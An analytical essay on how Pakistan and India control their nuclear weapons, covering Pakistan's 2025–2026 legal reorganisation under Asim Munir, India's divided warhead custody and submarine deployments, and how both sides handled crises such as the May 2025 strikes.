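In 2011 Pakistan introduced Nasr, a ballistic missile with a range of only 60 to 70 kilometres. It was a response to "Cold Start", a reported Indian plan to punish Pakistan with a quick conventional invasion, limited enough to avoid nuclear retaliation. Kidwai said in 2015 that Pakistani planners had expected eight or nine Indian brigades, about 32,000 to 36,000 troops, to cross the border within two to four days. By threatening those troops with a small nuclear weapon, Pakistan meant to persuade India that no war could stay below the nuclear threshold.

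A missile with this range has to be close to the fighting. It must leave storage early because an army with two days to stop an invasion has no time to collect warhead parts. In the field it would be near conventional units whose commanders have no say in nuclear decisions and use a separate communications network. Indian aircraft would be hunting for it, and Indian tanks might reach it. Central command would be least able to restrain an officer who had lost radio contact and was about to lose the weapon to the enemy.

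Pakistani officials say this problem does not arise, because the Authority will keep central control of every weapon, including short-range ones, in all conditions of war. Kidwai repeated the assurance at Stanford University in March 2015. But Khan also reports that officials have spoken of contingency plans for both "centralized control and organized pre-delegation". He thinks the system could shift towards "partial pre-delegation" once the weapons are in the field. Under that arrangement, commanders who physically have the weapons would follow standing procedures with clear instructions for a breakdown in communications.

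The two official positions need not contradict each other. The Authority may hold all launch authority in peacetime and have a plan, so far unused, to delegate some of it. Describing this arrangement as "central control" would be loose but not quite false.

If the Division keeps the codes until the last moment, a commander may be ordered to fire and be unable to, but if it sends them forward with the missiles in case the link fails later, the lock no longer restrains that commander. Khan doesn't say which Pakistan would do. He expects, following the political scientist Christopher Clary, that if Indian forces were invading, making sure the weapons worked would take priority over preventing unauthorised use. Pakistan has never come close enough to using Nasr to test this forecast.

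The navy may face a similar problem. In 2017 Pakistan tested a cruise missile from a submerged platform, as a step towards putting nuclear weapons on its diesel submarines. When Khan wrote in 2019, the navy had not decided whether the submarines would patrol continuously or wait in harbour. Continuous patrols would take complete weapons out of the Division's depots.

### Kidwai's four conditions

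Early in 2002, with the Indian and Pakistani armies mobilised against each other, Kidwai told two visiting Italian scientists what might lead Pakistan to use nuclear weapons. Khan lists four conditions:

- India invades and takes a large part of Pakistan's territory.
- India destroys a large part of its forces.
- India strangles its economy, for example with a naval blockade.
- India stirs up instability inside Pakistan to prepare for an invasion, as Pakistanis believe it did in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, in 1971.

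Kidwai did not say how much loss of territory or forces, or how long a blockade, would lead Pakistan to use nuclear weapons. Khan explains that planners thought it dangerous to be precise. If Pakistan announced a high threshold, India would know how much conventional war it could fight safely. If Pakistan announced a very low one, India might not believe it and might test it. So Pakistan chose to show resolve, keep the details secret and leave India to work out the risk.

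The vagueness of these conditions helps deterrence, but it is one reason not to treat them as a list of triggers. They would work poorly as standing orders, because an officer who had lost contact with the Authority could not tell from them whether India had taken enough territory to justify nuclear use. Either Pakistan has more exact instructions that it keeps secret, or the conditions are meant for the Authority's own judgement and for Indian readers.

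The conditions are also nearly a quarter of a century old and predate the Nasr missile. They do not list an attack on nuclear sites separately, although it could count as destroying forces, and they do not mention cyber attack. In 2016 the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, implied a much lower threshold when he said that Pakistan would not hesitate to use its tactical weapons "if anyone steps on our soil", though ministers say such things for effect. Kidwai's later statements concern principle more than thresholds. In 2024 he stressed that Pakistan has no policy of no first use.

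### The 27th Amendment and the August 2026 laws

In November 2025 Pakistan's parliament passed the 27th Amendment to the constitution, which reorganised the top of the armed forces. The army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, also became Chief of Defence Forces, with authority over the navy and air force. The amendment abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs from 27 November. The Commander of the National Strategic Command, a new post, took over running the three services' strategic forces together.

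The commander comes from the army. The prime minister appoints the commander for three years on Munir's recommendation, and can renew the term for another three on the same basis. Extensions can't be challenged in court, according to The Express Tribune. The post stayed empty for months before the government announced on 24 July 2026, in the Press Information Department's *PR No. 218* (2026), that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had appointed Aamer Raza, until then the army's chief of the general staff.

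The old chairmanship had a substantive role in nuclear matters, at least on paper. Khan writes that the Strategic Plans Division worked under the chairman, who had operational control of the strategic forces. While the post existed, a senior officer other than the army chief therefore stood between the army chief and the arsenal. EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, calls the post ceremonial but adds that it embodied some balance between the services.

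Critics say that Munir alone now controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The Wire, an Indian outlet, goes furthest, writing that the amendment "fully centralises Pakistan's nuclear authority in Munir" and that he heads the National Strategic Command. The second claim is wrong, since Raza heads the command, but Raza owes the job to Munir and needs him for a second term. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) reports that Munir will also have full command over the Strategic Plans Division. It adds that removing the Chief of Defence Forces takes a two-thirds majority in parliament, while a simple majority can remove a prime minister.

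The counterargument is that the National Command Authority still exists and the prime minister still chairs it. The Quint, also Indian, describes Raza's command as an operational headquarters and says that the Authority keeps ultimate control over nuclear policy and use. StratNews Global cites the Pakistani newspaper Dawn for the same point, but also reports "buzz" that the Authority's role will be merely informational. Nothing in the published law supports this gossip.

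An article in South Asian Voices defends the reorganisation as safer, arguing that fewer bureaucratic divisions reduce the risk of accidental escalation and that closer oversight restrains weapons programmes that had operated autonomously. Pakistan has had such a programme, in which the poorly supervised scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But a single chain of command also removes people who might object to an order. Another South Asian Voices article cites Pakistani analysts who think that putting operational control in one office makes the command system more vulnerable in a crisis.

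For nine months the law on the Authority did not match the constitution, because it still named a chairman of the joint chiefs, a post that no longer existed. Parliament fixed this on 20 August 2026. According to the Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026), an opposition lawmaker complained that her side had not received copies of the bills, and the law minister told members to look on their tablets. The opposition leader asked for two or three days to read them, but the government went ahead and the opposition walked out. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *Acts of Parliament*, the official list, includes both measures under that date.

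The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) replaces the chairman of the joint chiefs with the army chief throughout the old law. Because the army chief already had a seat on the Authority, the Act gives the spare seat to the Commander of the National Strategic Command. The prime minister remains chairman. Dawn's *President appoints Field Marshal Munir as country’s first chief of defence forces* had questioned whether the navy and air force chiefs would keep their seats, and they do. The Authority still has five civilians and four officers, but two of the officers must now come from the army, and the Commander depends on the army chief for the job.

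Replacing the joint chiefs' chairman with the army chief in the Act may matter more than the change in the Authority's seats. Khan understood the 2010 Act to let the prime minister delegate the Authority's powers to the chairman or to the head of the Strategic Plans Division. If he read it correctly, the prime minister may now delegate them to the army chief. The army chief could then lawfully do alone what the critics say he can already do. There is no public sign that Sharif has delegated any of these powers to Munir.

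The second law, the Gazette of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026), covers the armed forces as a whole. It gives the Chief of Defence Forces operational command, for which the holder is responsible to the federal government, and oversight of matters with joint and "strategic" implications. The Act overrides any other law that conflicts with it but does not mention nuclear weapons or the Authority, so lawyers could dispute whether it overrides the Authority's control of those weapons. Parliament passed the two laws together and presumably intended both to apply.

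This second law also lets Munir retire or discharge officers, except those appointed under the constitutional article on military command. The exception seems to protect Raza, so Munir may find it hard to dismiss him, even though it would have been hard to appoint Raza without Munir's involvement. The exception probably does not protect the general who runs the Strategic Plans Division.

Neither law mentions that Division. The amended Act leaves it in place as the Authority's secretariat, but the public texts don't specify how it divides the work with Raza's new command. Both would answer to Munir, but if the Division keeps the warheads and Raza's headquarters controls the launchers, the two organisations will still have to cooperate before anyone can fire a weapon. That would change if the new command absorbed the Division's guards and depots, because one organisation would then control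 both warheads and launchers.

The critics are therefore more accurate about who holds power than about what the law says. They also tend to exaggerate how much has changed, since by Khan's account no prime minister has had real control of the arsenal since 1977. A prime minister could lawfully refuse to authorise a nuclear strike, but would have to uphold that refusal against a field marshal whose subordinates guard the warheads, command the launchers and probably keep the codes.

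## India: custody divided between scientists and soldiers

In Pakistan, one military organisation guards the warheads and probably holds the codes. India's civilian leaders, by contrast, long left the parts of each warhead with two groups of government scientists and gave the armed forces only the missiles and aircraft. A general acting without authorisation would therefore have had no warheads to load on them.

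*Command and Control of Nuclear Weapons in India* (Ramana and Borja, 2019) describes three custodians. The Department of Atomic Energy held the fissile cores, the pieces of nuclear material in which the chain reaction takes place. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's weapons laboratories, held the rest of each warhead. The armed forces held the delivery systems. Ramana and Borja base this account on two scholars of the Indian programme, Gaurav Kampani and Ashley Tellis, rather than on official documents. They also warn that secrecy makes a full account of Indian command and control difficult.

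### Why no custodian could launch alone

| Custodian | What it held | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Atomic Energy | Fissile cores | The explosives and electronics that set off a core, and any means of delivery |
| DRDO | The rest of the warhead | The core, without which there is no nuclear explosion, and any operational missile or aircraft |
| Armed forces | Missiles and aircraft | The whole warhead |

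No two of the three could have carried out a nuclear strike without the third. The scientists could have built a complete warhead but had no bomber or missile unit to deliver it. DRDO and the armed forces could have assembled a missile with everything except the core.

Nobody has published the assembly sequence, but the custody arrangement implies most of it. The political leadership would have told both scientific agencies to release their parts. The agencies' staff would have brought the parts together, fitted the core and handed the finished warhead to a military unit. The unit would have mated it to a missile or aircraft and waited for an order to use it. At each handover, someone outside the armed forces could have asked whether the instruction was genuine.

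Divided custody is a stronger barrier than Pakistan's arrangement. Pakistan may also store its warheads in parts, but one organisation appears to control all the parts. India's barrier lasted only until the handover, because the scientists could not stop a unit that had a complete warhead. Divided custody also made the arsenal vulnerable, since an enemy could have made the other parts useless by destroying the stores of cores.

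### The book in the safe

Indian civilians kept the armed forces at a distance from both nuclear planning and the warheads. According to Kampani, before the 1998 nuclear tests the military apparently did not know how many weapons India had or how the government would use them in a war. The civilians had nevertheless written detailed instructions for emergencies.

V. S. Arunachalam, a former head of DRDO and scientific adviser to the prime minister, told the Harvard political scientist Stephen Rosen what would happen if a nuclear explosion destroyed New Delhi. A certain theatre commander, he said, would go to a safe, take out a book and "begin reading at page one, paragraph one", following it step by step. Rosen, who published the remark in 1996, judged the system rudimentary but adequate for India's needs.

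If the book authorised a launch, this was pre-delegation in a state with some of the tightest civilian control of any nuclear-armed state. Civilian leaders kept the weapons out of soldiers' hands but left an officer instructions to follow if they were killed. The arrangement had the same purpose as the Soviet Perimeter system, but Arunachalam mentioned no sensors or command rockets, only an officer who would have to recognise that the capital had been destroyed.

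Nobody has published the book's instructions to the commander. They may have ordered a strike or begun with a list of people to contact. The commander would also have needed warheads. Either the scientists would already have handed them over during the crisis, or they had their own instructions for assembling them without word from Delhi. Arunachalam's remark, as Ramana and Borja quote it, doesn't mention either possibility. It is one insider's description of a system now about thirty years old.

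### The command structure announced in 2003

The government's advisory board on national security published a draft nuclear doctrine in August 1999. The draft, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*, gave the authority to release nuclear weapons to the prime minister "or the designated successor(s)". It never became official policy. Ramana and Borja point out that much of it describes goals, such as a command system that would survive an attack, as if India had already achieved them.

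On 4 January 2003 the Prime Minister's Office (2003) announced an official structure, the Nuclear Command Authority. Its Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, is the only body that can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Its Executive Council, under the national security adviser, gives advice and carries out the Political Council's orders. A cabinet committee also approved a new Commander-in-Chief of the Strategic Forces Command to "manage and administer" all the strategic forces. The Arms Control Association noted at the time that it was unclear whether this structure was new or had already existed in secret.

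Ten years later Shyam Saran, a former foreign secretary who then chaired the advisory board, added some details in a speech, *Is India's Nuclear Deterrent Credible?* (Saran, 2013). He said that the Political Council includes the ministers of defence, home affairs and external affairs, and that the three service chiefs and the head of the Strategic Forces Command sit on the Executive Council. The body that authorises nuclear use therefore seems to have no military members, whereas Pakistan's National Command Authority has four. Saran did not say whether the ministers vote or whether the prime minister can act without them.

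In the 2003 announcement, the government also approved "alternate chains of command" for retaliation "in all eventualities". Saran described an alternate command authority that would take over if an attack disabled the regular one, but did not identify its members. The official doctrine allows only civilian political leaders to authorise a nuclear strike, so the alternates ought to be civilians too. If none of them survived, India would again face Arunachalam's problem, and the government has not published its answer.

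Saran also said that the authority "works on a two-person rule for access to armaments and delivery systems". This is the clearest public claim about an Indian procedural control, but it covers only access and does not specify whether two people must also act together to launch. He mentioned a new Strategic Armament Safety Authority, which would review how India stores and transfers nuclear weapons, including those for submarines. He did not mention code locks.

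Saran stressed that he was giving his own views, not the government's. He had reason to present the Indian system at its best, since he was answering critics who called India's deterrent symbolic or badly run and was contrasting India's civilian control with the Pakistani army's control of its arsenal. But he complained that secrecy had become counterproductive and urged the government to release the full doctrine, which suggests that he expected the details to support his account.

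### No first use and its exception

India's 2003 doctrine allows nuclear weapons only "in retaliation against a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere". Because of the word "anywhere", a nuclear strike with Pakistan's short-range Nasr missile on Indian troops inside Pakistan would meet this condition. The doctrine commits India to "massive" retaliation, and Saran insisted that it made no difference to India whether an attacker called its weapon tactical or strategic.

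The doctrine makes one exception, for a major biological or chemical attack on India or its forces, after which India "will retain the option" of nuclear retaliation. This exception complicates another promise in the same document, not to use nuclear weapons against states that don't have them, because such a state could carry out a chemical attack. Kristensen and Korda conclude in *Indian nuclear forces* that the conditions on this second promise are uncertain.

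Neither India's no-first-use pledge nor its exception covers conventional or cyber attacks, even on nuclear sites, so the doctrine, read literally, rules out a nuclear response to them. In November 2018 the Prime Minister's Office (2018) said India remained committed to no first use as the cabinet committee had set it out in 2003.

As in China, storing warheads apart from missiles suited India's promise to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation. But the 2003 announcement did not commit India to separate storage. Outsiders inferred the practice, and India could end it without changing its published policy.

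### Canisters and submarines

DRDO has been sealing its newer Agni missiles in canisters. Kristensen and Korda list the Agni-V, which has a range of more than 5,000 kilometres, as in service, with eight launchers and up to three warheads on each. The shorter-range Agni-P is still in development. If India fits complete warheads before sealing the canisters, which suits the design, the scientists lose their part in any later decision to launch.

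The strategist Bharat Karnad called missiles in such canisters "ready-to-fire weapons" in 2017 and argued that they would let India launch on warning, or even strike first if it had reliable intelligence of a coming attack. Ramana and Borja reason more cautiously that if India wants canisters for quick launching, the warheads should already be on the missiles. Missiles from Pakistan would leave little time to act on a warning, but India reportedly has two Israeli-made Green Pine radars, bought in 2002, and was acquiring satellites that could contribute to early warning.

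The political scientist Vipin Narang concluded in 2018 that the picture of a disassembled and de-mated Indian force "may no longer be accurate". He cited DRDO's claim that the Agni-V could launch "from anywhere at anytime", according to *Is India Putting Nuclear Warheads to Sea?*, an AI-assisted explainer in the magazine India's World. A DRDO video of a January 2015 test showed the canister's seal intact until launch. The video is decent evidence that the missile can launch without anyone first opening the canister, but weak evidence of what the canisters hold from day to day, because a test missile does not carry a live warhead and engineers choose when to load it.

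Submarines make divided custody harder to maintain, because a crew that must stay hidden can't return to port to collect its warheads. In 1984 General K. Sundarji, a prominent supporter of nuclear weapons who later led the army, wrote that commanders could reliably connect land-based missiles to a communications network, but that missile submarines "pose serious problems".

India announced the first "deterrence patrol" of its first missile submarine, INS Arihant, in November 2018. The announcement did not make clear what the submarine had carried. According to India's World, an unnamed former admiral told the Indian outlet The Wire that the launch tubes held nuclear-tipped missiles. In 2024, Kristensen and Korda thought this unlikely. The admiral may have known more than they did, but nobody can check an anonymous officer's claim, and a navy gains prestige if people believe its first deterrence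 patrol carried nuclear weapons.

Saran said in 2013 that India needed at least three such submarines to keep one always at sea. The third, INS Aridhaman, entered service on 3 April 2026. The government made no formal announcement, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), though the defence minister posted a message in Hindi that translates roughly as "Not words but power, 'Aridhaman'!"

### SIPRI's 12 warheads

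Kristensen and Korda estimate that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026, of which 178 were in storage and about 12 may have been deployed. Their table for the previous year listed no deployed Indian warheads. They write that India "may have started" to put a small number of warheads on a single submarine that occasionally patrols, but that the assessment "comes with considerable uncertainty".

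They base this judgement on the canisters and the patrols, both of which they had pointed to in 2024, when they still counted no warheads as deployed. For China, they also cite private remarks by US officials about armed submarines. They cite nothing similar for the Indian deployment, although in 2024 they listed private conversations with defence officials among their general sources on India's arsenal.

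The number 12 seems to come from the submarine's missile capacity. Arihant has four launch tubes, each able to hold three short-range K-15 missiles, and Kristensen and Korda assign one warhead to each missile. In 2024 they already believed that India had delivered 12 warheads for possible use on Arihant. The later estimate therefore looks like a new judgement about where those warheads are, not a count of warheads aboard. The number aboard would be zero if the submarine sails with empty tubes or dummy warheads.

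The short range of the K-15 is a reason for doubt. Singh (2026), in *Practice Makes Deterrence*, thinks India is most likely to keep its submarines in the Bay of Bengal. From there the missile, which can fly about 700 kilometres, could not reach China's main cities, and Singh considers it even less useful against Pakistan. An armed patrol would therefore give the navy practice but add little to deterrence, and civilian leaders who had guarded the cores for decades might not think practice worth the risk. The case for arming submarines will be stronger when the K-4 missile, with a range of 3,500 kilometres, is ready, which Kristensen and Korda expect in 2027.

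The Indian Ministry of Defence has not confirmed any of the estimate, according to India's World. Some newspapers nevertheless reported it as established fact. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the press release that accompanied the yearbook, said only that China and India "may now occasionally deploy" a small number of warheads on missiles. National Herald's headline, *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads on missiles in peacetime, says SIPRI* (2026), drops the "may", although the article includes it when describing the finding. The Wire (2026) italicised the "may" but then wrote that the two countries "have taken to preparedness" with mounted warheads.

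SIPRI reclassified about 12 of India's 190 warheads as deployed, and it counts deployed warheads as part of the stockpile. The Pioneer's *India deployed nuclear warheads, claims SIPRI* reported instead that SIPRI had classified India's arsenal as deployed rather than stockpiled, and called the finding "a massive departure" from decades of Indian policy. The Indian government has announced no change of policy. If SIPRI is right, India has changed a practice that the government never described in its published doctrine.

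### Can procedure replace separation?

Singh wants India to go further and routinely mate warheads to missiles on peacetime patrols. He argues that waiting for a crisis would be more dangerous, because a rival might see the navy loading warheads in port and take it for a step towards war, or attack the submarines before they could leave. He would rely on careful vetting, better training and several independent communication links instead of keeping warheads and missiles apart. He describes India's existing civilian control as "overzealous" and wants leaders to trust the armed forces more.

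Ramana and Borja worry that once a complete warhead sits on a missile, it becomes potentially easier for a lower-level official to launch it without authority, though they write that this may still not be possible. As counterevidence, they cite Indian officials and officers who told Narang, in interviews for a 2013 article, that "highly centralized procedural control" still existed. Those interviewees had an interest in saying so, and they spoke before Arihant's first patrol.

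Divided custody could prevent even an entire military service from launching nuclear weapons without authorization. On a submarine whose missiles are already fitted with warheads, only a code sent from outside could do this, since a two-person rule does not restrain a captain whose crew obeys. South Asian Voices (2026) suggests that India may keep political control through permissive action links, which require such a code, but offers no evidence that Indian submarines have them. If they don't, and the submarines routinely carry armed missiles, the crew's discipline would be the main barrier to an unauthorized launch.

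Codes again raise the question of what happens if Delhi is destroyed. Britain reportedly addresses this by placing a letter from the prime minister on each missile submarine, much like the book in Arunachalam's safe. Singh acknowledges that such letters could allow an unauthorised launch and thinks India can do without them, because it has plenty of room to hide land-based weapons and has promised not to strike first. His proposal is coherent if India accepts that a submarine cut off from every surviving leader will not fire. South Asian Voices instead assumes that an armed submarine must have some advance authority to launch, or at least the physical ability to do so, to be useful after a first strike.

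A choice between these two views would reveal more about Indian use control than the number of warheads at sea. It would also affect Pakistan, whose air and missile bases India struck in May 2025. South Asian Voices warns that Pakistan might respond to a readier Indian force by delegating authority over its own weapons in peacetime. Pakistani officials say they do not delegate this authority in peacetime.

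## How nuclear-armed states responded when strategic sites were hit or threatened

Codes, custody rules and separate storage matter most in a crisis, when leaders are frightened and short of time. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so none of these controls has visibly failed. But enemies have several times threatened or hit sites that a nuclear-armed state needs for its deterrent. China faced such a threat in 1969, Pakistan faced a stray missile in 2022 and deliberate strikes in 2025, and Russia lost bombers and probably radars to Ukrainian drones in 2024 and 2025.

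### China's alert of October 1969

On 2 March 1969, Chinese soldiers attacked a Soviet border patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed river island, and killed several of the guards. Over the following months, Moscow alternated between offering talks and hinting that it might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's young nuclear programme (Gerson 2010, *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*). According to a State Department memorandum published by the National Security Archive, a KGB officer asked how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear facilities.

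China's leaders dismissed the hints until 27 August, when CIA director Richard Helms told the press that Moscow had been sounding out Eastern European governments about such an attack. Gerson thinks Beijing began to believe the threat because Washington had taken it seriously enough to publicise it. Within a day, China's leaders had ordered a mobilisation in the border provinces and told people in the major cities to dig air-raid shelters.

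The leaders knew very little about what Moscow intended, and historians are still uncertain. Chen and Wilson, in *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement*, mention reports that Soviet leaders considered using nuclear weapons. O'Neill, in *Nixon intervention saved China from Soviet nuclear attack*, credits Nixon with stopping them. Gerson finds no evidence that Moscow ever seriously contemplated a nuclear strike and thinks the threats were meant to force China into negotiations. A Soviet defector claimed that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use multi-megaton weapons and that another senior officer warned this would mean world war. Gerson's reading is still more persuasive, because generals can argue about an option that no one plans to carry out.

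China responded mainly by threatening a long conventional war. Its nuclear force was small. The CIA credited it with fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, and Mao Zedong had told a visitor in 1968 that China was "in a sense" still a non-nuclear power. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport on 11 September, Zhou told him that China would treat the destruction of its nuclear bases as war and "would fight to the bitter end". Soviet leaders had reason to take this seriously, since most of their military specialists feared China's enormous army, though not its missiles. China also tested two nuclear devices in late September, but it delayed announcing them and its press barely mentioned them.

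The meeting made Chinese leaders more afraid. They noticed that Kosygin had not specifically ruled out a nuclear attack, and that senior officials had not met him at the airport when he returned home. Lin Biao, the defence minister, expected a surprise attack on 1 October, China's national day. When none came, the leaders took this as a sign that one was still coming. They now expected it on the eve of the border talks, due to open on 20 October, and worried that the aircraft bringing the Soviet delegation might carry nuclear weapons. On 14 October, at Mao's suggestion, the party advised central leaders to leave Beijing. Mao went to Wuhan, Lin to Suzhou and key officers to a hardened command centre in the hills west of the capital. According to O'Neill, Lin ordered 940,000 soldiers, 4,000 aircraft and 600 vessels to scatter from their bases.

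On 18 October Lin issued the directives known as the "No. 1 Order". In one, he ordered the Second Artillery, as the missile force was then called, to begin "launching preparations". This is China's only known nuclear alert.

How far Lin acted alone is disputed. Gerson writes that Lin gave the order without Mao's prior approval, but Mao may still have learned of it soon afterwards and let it stand. Mao had proposed dispersing the leadership only four days earlier, so Lin may have believed he was carrying out Mao's wishes. The party had reason to present the order as a usurpation, because it denounced Lin as a traitor after he died fleeing China in 1971. Much of the detail comes from the memoirs of Lin's secretary, who had reason to portray Lin as careful.

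In those accounts, Lin insisted that Mao must personally approve any launch. An aide had suggested adding "limiting words" to the order because a single missile fired by mistake could start a world war. Lin could raise the missile force's readiness, apparently on his own authority, but did not claim the right to fire. The approval requirement was a real restraint, but it was a sentence in an order, and nobody has shown that a lock or a separate custodian enforced it. The order also covered the DF-3, a missile that was not yet operational, so Lin did not know exactly what the force had.

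This episode casts some doubt on Cunningham's description of the present system, in which leaders on two senior bodies must authorise an alert. In the one real alert, one man seems to have given the order while the leadership was scattered across the country. The Soviet aircraft landed without incident and the talks began, so it is unknown whether missile crews cut off from Mao would have waited for his approval.

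### The BrahMos accident of March 2022

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos, a fast cruise missile it developed with Russia, into Pakistan. India blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, as Kimball (2022) reported in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not fire back. According to *Not much happened after India's accidental cruise missile launch into Pakistan*, published by CISAC, a Stanford University research centre, the missile damaged some property and both governments projected calm.

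Pakistan could not tell from the missile's type whether it carried a nuclear warhead. India maintains that its cruise missiles are conventional, but Pakistan believes the BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead, according to a Reuters report by Shah, Shahzad and colleagues. The two countries' 2005 agreement to notify each other of missile tests covers only ballistic missiles, according to the Stimson Center's *Political incentives will determine the next India-Pakistan missile agreement*. A notification rule would not have helped much here because the launch was accidental.

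Two years later the Indian Air Force gave the Delhi High Court a more embarrassing explanation. *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, a commentary in Pakistan's Express Tribune, summarises it. The crew had left the missile's combat connectors attached to a junction box, the convoy commander had not made sure they were disconnected, and the combat team ignored warnings and failed to stop the launch. The inquiry blamed human error, so the first official account had been wrong or at least incomplete.

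Several people could have prevented the launch, but none did. The nuclear forces of both countries rely on similar checks, in which one person disconnects something and another confirms it. If a crew made the same mistake with a nuclear-capable missile whose warhead was in a depot, the accident would be alarming but would not cause a nuclear explosion. India may be preparing to keep missiles in sealed canisters with their warheads installed, which would provide much less protection against such a mistake.

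There is no sign that Pakistan's use controls affected the outcome. A single missile landed in peacetime without exploding and hit no military target, so Pakistan's leaders had little reason to consider a nuclear response. A similar missile would have been harder for them to interpret during a war.

### India's strikes on Pakistani bases in May 2025

Three years later India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistan. The political scientist Christopher Clary reconstructs the conflict in *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) but warns that both governments made claims he could not verify. The conflict began after terrorists killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. On 7 May India struck nine sites it linked to terrorist groups, avoiding military targets. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft, perhaps as many as four, and the two sides then exchanged drone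 attacks for two nights.

On the night of 9–10 May, India struck at least eleven military sites. According to Kristensen and Korda, these included air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. One was Sargodha, an F-16 base previously assessed to have a nuclear role. Pakistan later sought contractors to repair its runway. Another was Nur Khan, an air base near the capital that shares a military cantonment with the Strategic Plans Division, which guards Pakistan's warheads. Clary notes that the Division's offices are more than a kilometre from the air base, and quotes the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, who judged that the damage was not enough to disable the bases.

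Rumours spread that India had also hit the Kirana Hills, next to Sargodha, where underground entrances may be used for handling weapons and missiles. Clary found little evidence beyond false reports of radiation leaks and videos of uncertain origin. But Kristensen and colleagues, writing later, thought local videos suggested at least one explosion there, possibly unintentional, with no apparent damage or injuries. India's air force denied targeting the site.

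Pakistan's leaders knew that conventional missiles were landing on their bases, but not how far India meant to go. *Indian strike on Rawalpindi's Nur Khan air base alarmed US* (The Week, 2025) reports that an American official told the New York Times that Pakistan's deepest fear was a decapitating attack on its nuclear command. The official said the strike on Nur Khan could have looked like a warning that India was able to carry out such an attack. Clary is more cautious, because India hit a site near nuclear offices and not the offices themselves, and nobody outside Pakistan knows how its leaders understood the strike.

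Outlook India's *Pakistan PM's Advisor Warns Of Near-Nuclear Crisis After BrahMos Missile Strike* reported that Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had only "30 or 45 seconds" to judge whether the BrahMos heading for Nur Khan was nuclear, and that a mistake could have led to nuclear war. The time may be right, but the conclusion doesn't follow if Pakistan stores its warheads in parts, because nobody could have fired one in 45 seconds and the impact would have shown within the minute that the missile was conventional. A misjudgement could still have led to a hurried order to assemble and disperse weapons. Sanaullah's version is more plausible if Pakistan had already readied some of them, but there is no public evidence that it had.

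Clary's chronology, converted here to Pakistani time, shows how quickly the crisis peaked and subsided.

| Time in Pakistan | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 May, about 21:00 | US Vice President J. D. Vance warns India's prime minister of a "dramatic escalation" |
| 10 May, after 01:10 | High-speed missiles attack air bases in Indian Punjab, according to India |
| About 02:30 | India strikes Nur Khan |
| By 05:00 | Pakistan announces operations against Indian air bases |
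| 07:30 | Reuters reports the military's statement that the prime minister has called a meeting of the National Command Authority |
| About 08:00 | Washington announces that Secretary of State Marco Rubio has spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
| By 10:30 | Pakistan's defence minister says that no meeting is scheduled |
| 15:00 | The two armies' operations chiefs agree to a ceasefire |

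The table also shows that India and Pakistan disagree about who escalated. India's timeline implies that Pakistani missiles were in the air before India struck Nur Khan, but Pakistan told Shah and colleagues that it attacked only after that strike.

Pakistan retaliated with only conventional weapons. It used large drones and, for the first time against India, short-range ballistic missiles. It claimed major damage at 15 air bases. India acknowledged limited damage at four locations, and Clary found no satellite or other images showing meaningful damage at any. He thinks most or all of the ballistic missiles probably missed or were intercepted.

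The closest Pakistan came to a nuclear response was the announced meeting of the National Command Authority, which may not have taken place. Defence minister Khawaja Asif told a Pakistani broadcaster that there had been "no meeting" and that none was scheduled (The Express Tribune, 2025). He also called the nuclear option "a very distant possibility", according to To Vima's *India-Pakistan clash intensifies as missiles fly, nuclear meeting ruled out*. The military may have announced a meeting only to alarm India and Washington, or the government may have called one and then dropped it when a ceasefire came within reach. Clary leans towards the second explanation and thinks the announcement may have prompted Rubio's call to Munir. The BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* (2025) treats the announcement as a calculated reminder of Pakistan's nuclear capability.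 Pakistan had given a similar reminder in February 2019, after India bombed a site near Balakot. It convened the Authority, and a senior official publicly told India to consider "what the [National Command Authority] means".

The announcement does not show where the warheads were. US officials were already worried before it, and before the strike on Nur Khan. Vance called Modi after the White House received what CNN described as alarming intelligence. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* cites a New York Times report that American concern rose particularly after Nur Khan, but Clary notes that this does not fit the timing of Vance's call. He suggests that US intelligence may have seen preparations to fire conventional ballistic missiles, or possibly changes in Pakistan's nuclear readiness. If it saw changes in readiness, Pakistan could alter the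 state of its arsenal without announcing a meeting of the Authority, and outsiders would be unwise to treat such an announcement as the first sign of an alert.

Separate storage may have encouraged restraint by making a quick nuclear response impossible, but there are many other possible explanations. India had taken no territory and left most of Pakistan's forces intact, so the conflict was far from the conditions that Kidwai described in 2002. Pakistan could hit back conventionally and tell its public that it had done so. American officials were offering a way out of the conflict. Kristensen and Korda also credit both governments with taking deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional.

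The ceasefire provides a little evidence about who had authority in Pakistan. Rubio appears to have secured agreement from Munir, or from the foreign minister soon afterwards, although the prime minister chairs the Authority. This is consistent with Khan's view that the army has effective control, but a secretary of state seeking a ceasefire would call the army chief in any case.

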